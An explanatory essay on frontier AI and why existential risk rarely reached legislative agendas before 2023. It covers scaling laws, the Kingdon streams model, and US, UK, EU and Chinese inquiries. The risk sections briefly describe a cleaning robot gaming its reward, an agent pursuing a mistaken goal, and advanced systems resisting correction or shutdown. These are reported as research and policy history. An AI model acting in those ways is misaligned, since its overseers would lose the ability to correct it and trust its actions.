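# What policy-makers understood of frontier AI, and why existential risk was rarely on legislative agendas

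## Frontier AI, existential risk and how a subject reaches a legislative agenda

*Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, defined frontier AI as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models then in existence. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. European Union law uses a wider term, "general-purpose AI model", for any model that can perform many tasks and that other firms can build into many products.

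Several legislatures now have laws or bills on frontier AI, some of which address mass casualties or AI that escapes human control. Almost no legislature had any before 2023, although by then OpenAI had been selling access to a large language model for about two years, and a small group of philosophers and computer scientists had been arguing for much longer that advanced AI might cause human extinction. What did lawmakers know about this industry before 2023, and why did its gravest alleged risk rarely figure in their work? The answer depends partly on what information was available at the time.

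### How companies make a frontier model

Frontier models acquire their abilities through deep learning, whereas programmers write ordinary software line by line. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe deep learning as training a network of simple processing units on examples. When the network makes an error, an algorithm slightly changes the strength of the connections between the units, and over very many examples the network learns patterns that no person put there. These connection strengths make up most of the model's parameters.

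For a language model, most of this work is pre-training, in which the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word or fragment of a word (a token). It guesses at random at first, then becomes more accurate. OpenAI's GPT-3, which the company described in May 2020, learned from 300 billion tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) lists the training mix as 60% filtered web pages, 22% a second set of web pages, 16% two collections of books and 3% English Wikipedia. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller, selected data so that its answers suit users and fit the company's rules. In 2023 the vast majority of computing power still went into pre-training. Bengio and colleagues report that by 2026 more of the gains were coming from later stages and from extra computation at the time of use.

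Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training, has a simple estimate. In a transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, which makes two operations. Working back through the network to correct the parameters costs about twice as much, so four more. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, therefore put the cost at about six operations per parameter per token:

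compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so the calculation is 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10^23 because they use the more precise count of 174.6 billion parameters. A machine performing a thousand trillion operations per second would need almost ten years to do this many. The formula ignores some operations, chiefly those in the "attention" step, where a transformer relates the words of a passage to one another, but in models of this kind that step typically accounts for less than a tenth of the total.

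*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the formula implies a trade-off between parameters and training text when a developer has a fixed budget. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, tried both options. Its Gopher model had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 325 billion tokens, while its Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.34 trillion tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives nearly the same compute for each, 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher and 5.6 × 10^23 for Chinchilla. Compute is therefore a better guide to the size of a training run than the number of parameters. A developer can also calculate it before training starts, which helps to explain why several later laws use it as a threshold.

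Kaplan and colleagues also found that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute grow together. Doubling the parameters alone, with enough data, cuts the error measure by about 5%. A company could therefore forecast the general improvement from a bigger training run and use that forecast to raise money, but it could not predict which specific abilities the bigger model would have. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic paper intended partly for policy-makers, gives the example of three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got such sums right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion version 8% of the time, and the full model 80% of the time. Nobody had programmed arithmetic into any of them. In a 2023 paper, the UK government noted that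 researchers disagree about how to interpret such jumps, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict which new abilities more compute would bring.

The breadth of these models also makes it hard to draft rules for them. AI Dungeon was a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3, and Ganguli and colleagues recount that players who found the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic. A regulator who classified products by purpose would have treated it as a game, despite that range.

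### Existential risk, and why experts disagree about it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm that humanity would survive, such as mass casualties. Laws that use the term set their own numerical thresholds. The EU's AI Act uses a separate term, systemic risk, for large-scale harm specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most capable general-purpose models. A legislature can write rules against catastrophes without taking a view on extinction, so a law on AI disasters is not by itself evidence that the legislators who passed it accepted the argument that AI poses an existential risk.

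Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that there must be "no clear path to regaining control". Its definition covers cases where systems actively undermine control and cases where people passively cede it.

The argument for existential risk begins with some companies' aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people, though definitions vary. Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in most fields, might come after it. Training shapes behaviour without giving developers full control over the goals behind it, so a system may pursue something they did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe a small example in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that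 always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. More resources and continued operation would help with almost any goal, so a very capable system with the wrong goal might resist correction. If it were also better than people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, people might fail to stop it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conclusion in his book *Superintelligence* that humanity could quickly become extinct, because human beings depend on resources that such a system could put to other uses.

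Experts dispute nearly every step of this argument: whether AI of the required ability is anywhere near, whether trained systems would hold stable goals of their own, and whether developers would notice problems in time to fix them. Much also depends on what people let a system access. A customer-service chatbot has few of the opportunities that a system with access to cloud computing would have. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control, and that there was too little evidence to tell whether their behaviour would carry over to stronger systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, from August, cites newer experiments on shutdown resistance and self-replication, but treats them as evidence about component abilities, not about full loss of control.

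Estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI differ enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who considers it effectively zero. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, covers a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One version of the question, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", drew 1,321 replies. The median answer was 5%, but a minority who gave much higher numbers raised the mean to 16.2%. Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% when the organisers asked a similar question beforehand,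 and people who come to such events are hardly a neutral sample. The 2025 survey on disagreement found that many machine learning specialists had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, which makes a low estimate from them less authoritative. However, people who do study the subject may have taken it up because it already worried them.

### What a policy-maker could have known by the end of 2022

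"Understanding AI" can mean knowing how the technology works, knowing the industry (who builds the models, at what cost and with what stated aim), or knowing the arguments about risk. A person can easily have one kind of knowledge without the others. A minister may have met the head of every large AI laboratory and not know that models can develop abilities nobody planned. An official who can explain a neural network may never have heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and a reader of Bostrom may not know that any company is trying to build what he describes.

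The public record on the technology was fairly full. OpenAI had published GPT-3's size, training data and compute in 2020, and the scaling laws were public before that. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports on a workshop whose participants found it remarkable that new abilities emerged "merely from scaling". By June 2022 it was also public that Google's PaLM had used roughly eight times the compute of GPT-3. Researchers had written most of this for one another, though the Anthropic paper with its policy proposals was something of an exception. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, legislators could try the technology themselves without reading the research.

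The industry was also visible, though less completely. Ganguli and colleagues name eleven large models from early 2022 or before, whose makers included firms in the United States, Britain, China, South Korea and Israel. Brown and colleagues mention that Microsoft provided the cluster used to train GPT-3, and Microsoft had announced a billion-dollar investment in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI was open about its aim in its 2018 charter, which discussed AGI and defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. One participant in the workshop on GPT-3 compared the effort behind such models to a large particle accelerator, but companies could train them without a legislature voting the money, as it does for an accelerator. Companies kept some of the most useful facts private, including their exact spending, their safety tests and the state of their next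 model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but announced it only in March 2023, so even a diligent legislator at the end of 2022 could not have known what the best model could do.

The arguments about risk had been available to general readers since *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years at about one in ten. His figures for other dangers, which *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reprints, were about one in 30 for an engineered pandemic and one in 1,000 for nuclear war. These are one scholar's judgements, and nobody can check them against past cases. In a 2022 survey of 738 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. A policy-maker who looked into the subject would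 have found a minority concern with some respectable support, a good deal of scorn from experts, and no agreed way to measure the danger.

### How a subject reaches the agenda

Public information does not by itself produce legislation. The policy agenda is the set of problems to which a government or legislature gives serious attention at a given time. It is short, and most conditions that someone considers dangerous never reach it. In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon published the best-known account of how subjects get onto the agenda, and others have since developed his account as the multiple streams framework. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) applies the framework to American AI policy and stresses its starting assumptions that the people involved are short of time, come and go, and are often unsure what they want.

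Kingdon distinguished three streams of activity that run partly independently of one another.

- In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should deal with. Statistics can bring this about, or feedback from existing programmes, or a focusing event, which is a sudden and visible event such as an accident.
- In the policy stream, specialists in and around government work on possible solutions, often for years and before anyone has asked for them. Proposals survive if they look technically and financially feasible and fit prevailing values.
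- In the political stream, the public mood, the pressure of interest groups and the make-up of the government decide how receptive those in power are.

Policy-makers are most likely to act on a subject when the streams meet, a usually brief moment that Kingdon called a policy window. People he called policy entrepreneurs use it to attach a solution they already have to the problem of the day. They also compete over the issue frame, which is the aspect of a subject that is emphasised. The same AI model can be presented to a committee as a matter of innovation, rivalry with China or ethics, and each frame favours different remedies.

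American drug law offers an example. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the pharmaceutical industry in 1959 and later introduced a bill that, among other things, required firms to prove that their drugs worked. By the early summer of 1962 his opponents had largely gutted it. That July the press reported that thalidomide, a sedative on sale in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, and that a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration had kept it off the American market. Kefauver's bill was already before Congress when the public wanted action, and in October Congress unanimously passed a strengthened version. The bill fit the problem only loosely, because thalidomide was unsafe rather than ineffective and the existing rules had stopped its sale.

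The framework explains why a subject gets attention but does not show whether it deserves it. A danger can stay off the agenda because nobody has a workable proposal, because no event has made it visible, or because policy-makers have considered it and reasonably decided that other things come first.

### Where legislatures get technical advice

Few legislators are scientists, and they learn about technology mostly from other people. Their personal staff are usually generalists. Committee staff know more and have a large say in who testifies at hearings. Each witness gets a few minutes to speak and each member a few minutes to ask questions, so what a committee hears depends heavily on whom it invites. General research services, such as the Congressional Research Service in Washington and the House of Commons Library in London, answer members' questions and write briefings. Legislators get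 the rest of their information free of charge from companies and campaign groups, which have an interest in the outcome.

Some legislatures also have offices that study technology in depth. The first well-known one was the Office of Technology Assessment, which the US Congress set up in 1972 under a board drawn equally from both parties and both chambers. The office wrote about 750 studies on subjects from nuclear war to genetic engineering. In 1995 a new Republican majority that was cutting spending withdrew the office's funding, and it closed, though Congress never repealed the law that created it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, took up technology assessment on a small scale in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019.

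European parliaments, by contrast, set up their own bodies for technology advice. The European Parliament's panel for scientific and technological advice, known as STOA, dates from 1987, Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology from 1989, and the German Bundestag's technology assessment office from 1990. The British office is best known for briefings of about four pages, while the German one writes long commissioned studies. If legislatures neglected existential risk mainly because they lacked in-house expertise, one would expect these parliaments to have taken it up earlier than Congress did.

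Such offices work largely on questions that members or committees put to them, so they are better at improving an answer than at raising a subject nobody has asked about. They are also slow. A full study by the Office of Technology Assessment often took a year and a half or more, while less than two years separated GPT-3 from PaLM.

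## First official inquiries, 2014 to 2018

The warning that AI might end humanity first reached governments through a book and a few famous people, and hardly at all through their own technical advisers. In the spring of 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two other physicists, published an article warning against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that July. In October Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

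The open letter of January 2015 was much milder. The Future of Life Institute, a new American charity, circulated it around the time of a conference in Puerto Rico, and thousands of people eventually signed, including Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The signatories wanted more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial. They did not mention extinction or ask any government for rules. Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research grants.

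### The White House inquiry

In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy began a public inquiry into AI. It held five workshops with universities and other partners, including one in Pittsburgh on safety and control, and received 161 responses to its call for written comments. That October the National Science and Technology Council published the conclusions in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), prepared by a subcommittee with members from more than twenty departments and agencies.

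People who worried about advanced AI had a fair hearing. The council reproduced at length the list of problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research paper on how AI systems go wrong, and the paper's first author spoke in Pittsburgh. One problem on the list is reward hacking, in which a system meets its stated objective in a way that defeats the purpose. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own camera.

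The written comments included strong views on both sides. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the risks of advanced AI, reprinted passages on that subject in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), so the selection does not show how common each view was. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and that false perceptions of threat should not restrict research. It also wanted public money for a discipline of AI safety engineering. The US Chamber of Commerce thought that fears of rogue AI rested on the mistaken idea that machines could become sentient. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, said doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".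 But a respondent from Boeing saw "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" in AGI.

Bostrom's institute at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, proposed four research topics: how to supervise a system when feedback on its behaviour is scarce, stop it from resisting interruption, prevent reward hacking, and infer what its users want. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested public funding for work on aligning AI with users' values. Both proposals, from the people most concerned about the long term, were requests for research grants.

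The council reported, and shared, a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI, its term for AGI, "will not be achieved for at least decades". It acknowledged the scenario in which machines escape human control and leave people "extinct at worst", but concluded that long-run worries about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy".

Besides citing long timelines, the council argued that government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It reasoned that work on existing security, privacy and safety problems would build the capacity to handle worse ones later, and that government could meanwhile fund research on longer-term capabilities. A companion research plan listed long-term safety among its priorities. The council also wanted its subcommittee to watch for milestones toward general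 AI and report to senior officials, and it asked industry to keep government informed.

MIRI called the result "very promising", which is a reason not to read the report as a brush-off. President Obama took much the same line in an interview with *Wired* that autumn. He thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching, perhaps over three or five decades, so that later generations could "see it coming and figure it out". He also said, in a passage that the World Economic Forum (2016) quoted, that most people were worrying about their jobs and not about the singularity, the supposed point at which machines far surpass human intelligence. The White House's follow-up study that December, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), examined how automation would affect jobs and what government could do for workers.

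### Congress hears from OpenAI

On 30 November 2016, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, held what he believed was the first congressional hearing on AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016), listed five witnesses: Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University; a specialist in genomic medicine; a NASA scientist; and Greg Brockman, co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory less than a year old.

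Cruz opened by saying that the United States had to "remain a global leader" as China and other countries invested, according to Route Fifty (2016), a news site for state and local government. The Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016) noted that members seemed especially interested in removing barriers to innovation. In Kingdon's terms, Cruz had framed the issue as competition before anyone testified.

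Brockman's written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, fit that frame. He asked for more basic research funding, public contests to measure progress, and early coordination between industry and government on safety, security and ethics. He compared AI with the internet, whose builders had added security as an afterthought. He closed by arguing that America must lead in AI and that "the best way to ensure a good future is to invent it". He did not mention superintelligence or extinction, although he named Musk as one of OpenAI's two chairmen.

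Midway through his testimony, Brockman made a more informative statement: "We're moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones." Seven weeks earlier the White House had described a "broad chasm" between the two. The statements do not quite contradict each other, because Brockman meant systems that had a range of abilities and could improvise when they ran into trouble, which falls short of human-level performance at everything. He also warned that advanced AI had seemed "just around the corner for decades". Still, the co-founder of a laboratory that intended to build such systems had told senators that the shift was under way and that government should invest in forecasting it. A senator who read the testimony closely had good reason to ask him what he expected and when.

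Congress returned to the subject in June 2018, when the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee held a hearing on the difference between narrow and general intelligence. Brockman was again among the witnesses. According to the briefing paper, the hearing would examine research towards AGI and its "game-changing potential and implications". By then members of both chambers had heard in person from OpenAI, so a complete lack of contact with the industry cannot explain what Congress did next.

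### Two British parliamentary reports

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked the British government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The government could not produce one, and the committee then opened its own inquiry. It received 67 written submissions, heard 12 witnesses and visited DeepMind. Its report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), came out on 12 October, the same date as the White House report.

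Existential-risk researchers had better access to the House of Commons than to the Senate. The Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), the record of a session in May, lists joint written evidence from four organisations in the field, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a specialist in catastrophic risk at the Oxford institute, also appeared in person. The committee quoted him on problems MPs already recognised: why nobody could fully explain how DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten a champion at the board game Go, the need for transparency, and the privacy of medical data.

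The committee wrote that people still disagreed about when general AI might arrive and whether it was possible at all. It quoted a 2014 article in which Hawking and his colleagues said that dismissing the idea as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake ever", then turned to robots in the next paragraph. In its chapter on safety, the committee discussed how to verify systems that keep learning after release. It also mentioned DeepMind's work with Oxford on a "kill switch", code that would let people interrupt a system without the system learning to avoid interruption. This work addressed a small part of the loss-of-control problem, which the MPs treated as a matter of checking that software works.

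The MPs recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to identify principles, advise the government and encourage public debate. Their acting chair, Tania Mathias, thought it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations" (Business Insider, *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*), but she wanted careful scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social consequences to start at once.

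The House of Lords then held a longer inquiry into the same subject. A select committee chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses before publishing *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018. The report defined artificial general intelligence but dealt almost entirely with narrow systems. The peers reported that they had discussed superintelligent machines, but they set that long-term concern aside, believing the real opportunities and risks to be "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". They considered blanket regulation of AI inappropriate at that stage and proposed a five-part ethical code, one part of which would deny AI any autonomous power "to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". They also asked the government to convene a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to agree a common ethical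 framework.

### Brussels and Beijing

The European Parliament came closest to putting human survival into an official text. Its Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robotics in January 2015, and in May 2016 the group's rapporteur, the Luxembourg socialist Mady Delvaux, circulated a draft resolution. According to one recital, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades", and if people were unprepared, this might threaten their ability to control their creation and perhaps "to ensure the survival of the species".

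Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017 by 396 votes to 123. The final recital mentioned only a possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". The earlier references to a timescale of a few decades and to the survival of the species had been removed. The recital no longer named any danger, and no request to the Commission depended on it.

Members asked for a register of advanced robots, a European agency for robotics and AI, compulsory insurance, and a study of whether the most sophisticated robots should eventually have legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for damage they cause. An annexed code for designers called for kill switches. Only the Commission can propose EU legislation, so the resolution was a request. Electronic personhood attracted most of the attention, and in April 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter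 against it. Lawyers knew how to handle liability for accidents, but the earlier wording on survival had not led to any proposal they could draft as law.

China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. Specialists at the Chinese Academy of Engineering did much of the preparatory work, and the government held no public inquiry like those in Britain and the United States. The plan is mainly an industrial strategy. Its goals were for China to match the leading countries by 2020 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan.

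The risks the plan lists include disruption to employment, violations of privacy, and challenges to law and international norms, but it has no passage on human extinction. It calls for the "safe, reliable, and controllable" development of AI, and for China to be able to assess and control AI security by 2025. "Controllable" was already a stock term in Chinese technology policy, often used for equipment that foreign suppliers could not shut off or tamper with, and little in the plan suggests that the word expressed an early concern with losing control of AI.

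### Did "decades away" justify doing little?

The White House had one poll of experts available and described it accurately. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which had appeared in preliminary form in 2014, reported that half of the respondents thought human-level AI at least 50% likely by 2040. Yet the covering letter to the White House report called it "very unlikely" that machines would match broad human intelligence within 20 years, or by 2036, which is hard to reconcile with the poll. A footnote to the sentence about "at least decades" gave the range of expert opinion as "2030 to centuries from now", and 2030 was only 14 years away.

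Officials had reason to discount the poll. Müller and Bostrom approached 549 people, of whom 170 replied, and many had attended conferences on AGI, which attract enthusiasts. But even the small group drawn from the hundred most-cited AI researchers gave 2050 as the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence.

A better survey, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, was under way while the White House was holding its workshops. In it, 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences answered questions about timing and risk. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, and a 10% chance within nine. When the question was instead about automating every occupation, the 50% date moved to 122 years and the 10% date to 20. The two outcomes are nearly identical,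 so the 77-year difference shows that the forecast dates were worth little. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. Nearly half wanted more safety research, and only 11% thought the field already gave safety too much priority. The results came out in 2017, too late for the White House and Commons inquiries but in time for the Lords inquiry.

The White House also cited a review that found technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. Another review it cited, of 95 predictions about AI since 1950, found that most put general AI about 20 years away, whatever year they were made. The council reasonably took this history as a warning against excitement. But if nobody can forecast beyond ten years, "at least decades" is no more reliable than "within 20 years", and the proper conclusion is a wide range of dates, some of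 them early.

Even if advanced AI is a long way off, when to start preparing depends as much on how long preparation takes as on when the AI arrives. Researchers told the White House that major advances in computer science often take 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. If safety methods take as long, work on those needed in 2030 should have started in 2015, and work on those needed in 2040 has to start by 2025. Hawking and his colleagues had made the same point in the article that the Commons committee quoted, arguing that if a superior alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, people would hardly do nothing until it came.

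There was nonetheless a good case for holding back on legislation. Researchers saw no clear path to general AI, so a legislature could not have said which systems or firms a law should cover. The transformer design dates from June 2017, after four of these six inquiries and hearings had finished. An early law might have resembled the European Parliament's resolution, whose members imagined robots that needed registration and insurance. Such rules would have had little relevance to a language model. Premature restrictions could also have delayed real benefits, such as safer cars, and the experts who were most worried had mainly asked for research. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, from 2025, still defends a version of this argument. It recommends that policy-makers spend most of their time on more urgent risks, but insists that they understand the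 existential one.

The claim that government should do the same things whether or not it takes general AI seriously holds for research on reward hacking, which is useful in a cleaning robot and might be vital in a far more capable system. It does not hold for gathering information. A government that took general AI seriously would want to know what the leading laboratories were building and would want a legal right to ask, while one concerned only with biased sentencing software or drone safety could manage without that. The council warned that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and progress harder to monitor, but it still left reporting voluntary.

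Given what was known in 2016, it was sound not to regulate general AI, but the uncertainty about when it would arrive did not justify confidence about dates. A sensible government would have funded substantial safety research and made sure that it would notice if the forecast turned out wrong. The White House proposed a version of both. It suggested good milestones to watch for, such as a single system that handles many loosely defined tasks, or a model that learns to translate one pair of languages and can then quickly learn another pair, or learn to write poetry in Russian. But the monitoring depended on a subcommittee of officials and on voluntary briefings from industry. The administration left office in January 2017, three months after the report came out, and its successor was not obliged to continue it.

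## The European Union drafts its AI Act, 2018 to 2022

The European Union began work on AI rules two years before GPT-3. In April 2018 the European Commission published a strategy with three parts: more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and an ethical and legal framework. Official interest in the ethics of AI was recent. The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, quoted in EUobserver, had tried to raise the subject with the EU in 2016 and found it "remarkable" how many people told him he was wasting his time. In April 2021 the Commission proposed the first comprehensive law on AI. Its officials had mostly been thinking about products that do one job, such as face recognition, credit scoring and hiring software, and designed the law around them.

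### The expert group and its "longer-term concerns"

The Commission asked a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people from companies, universities and campaign groups to write ethics guidelines. The group released a draft in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), before presenting the final text on 8 April 2019. Under the voluntary guidelines, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust.

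The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) included a short sub-section on longer-term concerns, which the members called "highly controversial" within the group. It gave three examples: artificial consciousness, machines that form their own moral judgements and act on them, and AGI that improves itself without supervision. A footnote contained a brief version of the argument about loss of control. If an AGI built a more powerful successor, and that one built another, the values that the first designers had carefully put in might not survive. The members described such scenarios as speculative and perhaps very improbable, but because the harm could be very high, they wanted to keep the risks in view and invest in reducing the uncertainty about them.

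The final guidelines cover the same subject in a vaguer sub-section. The group removed the explanation of self-improvement and replaced the call for investment with a call for regular assessments. AGI and superintelligence appear only in a footnote, with the comment that many people consider them unrealistic.

For *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta interviewed Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, and several of his colleagues. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", things that Europe should never do with AI. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry representatives then pressed the group to delete the term from the whole document, and it did.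 Companies held 23 of the 52 seats and their lobby associations held another three, while specialists in ethics held four. In slides for an event at the European Parliament in March 2019, Metzinger (2019) wrote that no non-negotiable red lines remained and that the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated".

Klöver and Fanta report that Floridi and Virginia Dignum, an ethicist, also opposed the passage on long-term risks and threatened to leave the group if it stayed in. EUobserver points out that Floridi, like many of the EU's advisers, had extensive funding ties to large technology firms. Those ties are hardly needed to explain his scepticism, since he had argued in print in 2016 that truly intelligent machines were implausible. Metzinger himself thought the scenarios very unlikely and only wanted the group not to ignore them.

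He was a member of the group and lost the argument, and his account overstates the result a little. In an opinion piece excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he complained that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks", although a few sentences on them had survived. He also called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, backed him, but had helped him write passages that the group did not use. A comparison of the draft with the final text nonetheless supports his main claim. The Commission's advisers had the argument about self-improving AI in writing and cut it down. If Klöver and Fanta are right that the strongest resistance came from scholars of AI ethics, industry lobbying cannot be the whole explanation.

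### The White Paper of February 2020

Ursula von der Leyen, who became Commission president in December 2019, had promised to propose legislation on AI within her first hundred days. On 19 February 2020, within that period, the Commission instead published a White Paper for consultation.

The Commission proposed new binding requirements only for "high-risk" AI. To count as high-risk, a system generally had to be used in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as health care, transport or energy, and in a way that was itself risky. Hospital appointment software would normally meet only the first condition. A few uses, including recruitment and remote face recognition, would count as high-risk in any sector. The Commission was mainly concerned about injury, discrimination, loss of privacy, and the difficulty of getting compensation when software is at fault. It also wanted each duty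 to fall on whoever was best placed to deal with the risk, and observed that a developer may have little control over a product once others are using it.

Two months later, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the expert group, published *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* in Tagesspiegel Background. They complained that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts, many of whom were disappointed with its paper. The consultation drew more than 1,200 replies. OpenAI published its description of GPT-3 at the end of May, while the consultation was still open, and started selling access to the model soon afterwards.

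### The proposal of 21 April 2021

The Commission modelled its proposal on EU product-safety law, the system behind the CE mark on toys, lifts and medical devices. Under this system, a manufacturer decides what its product is for, identifies the risks of that use, designs the product to reduce them, documents the result and declares that the product meets the rules. It may then sell the product anywhere in the Union. National authorities check products on the market and can order recalls. This model suited the EU's legal powers, which are wide when it harmonises rules for the internal market and very narrow in matters of national security.

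Under the draft Act, a firm would first ask whether it had an "AI system", defined broadly as software that uses machine learning or certain other techniques to produce content, predictions, recommendations or decisions. It would then look at the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specified in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the firm that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The intended purpose largely determined the system's tier, which in turn determined the duties that applied.

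| Tier | What belonged to it | What the law would require |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Harmful subliminal manipulation; harmful exploitation of age or disability; social scoring by public authorities; live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions | No sale or use |
| High-risk | Safety components of products such as machinery and medical devices; listed uses in eight areas, among them critical infrastructure, education, employment, policing and border control | Risk management, good data, documentation, human oversight, an assessment before sale, monitoring afterwards |
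| Transparency | Chatbots, emotion recognition, deepfakes | Telling people what they are dealing with |
| Minimal | Everything else, such as spam filters | Nothing new; voluntary codes of conduct |

The Commission assumed that between 5% and 15% of AI applications would count as high-risk. It could add uses to the high-risk list later without a new law, but only within the same eight areas.

Some of the red lines Metzinger had worked on reappeared in this proposal. It included limited prohibitions on social scoring and live face recognition, and the objection to disguised AI became a duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. It did not cover autonomous weapons, because the Commission left out purely military systems. Lawyers could turn an objection to a particular use into a legal article. The Commission did not take up the worry about self-improving AGI, which concerned a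 system that did not exist and had no particular use.

### A worked example: the language model and the recruitment tool

Suppose a company in 2021 sells online access to a model like GPT-3. Customers send text and get text back, and the company does not say what the service is for. A start-up buys access and builds a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. How would the Commission's proposal have applied to the two firms?

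The model is an AI system because it uses machine learning to produce content, and no prohibition covers it. It would be high-risk only if its intended purpose were on the list of high-risk uses, and the company has not stated a purpose. The duty to tell people they are talking to a machine applies only to systems intended to interact with people, and a bare text service for programmers arguably is not one. The company therefore falls in the lowest tier and has no new duties.

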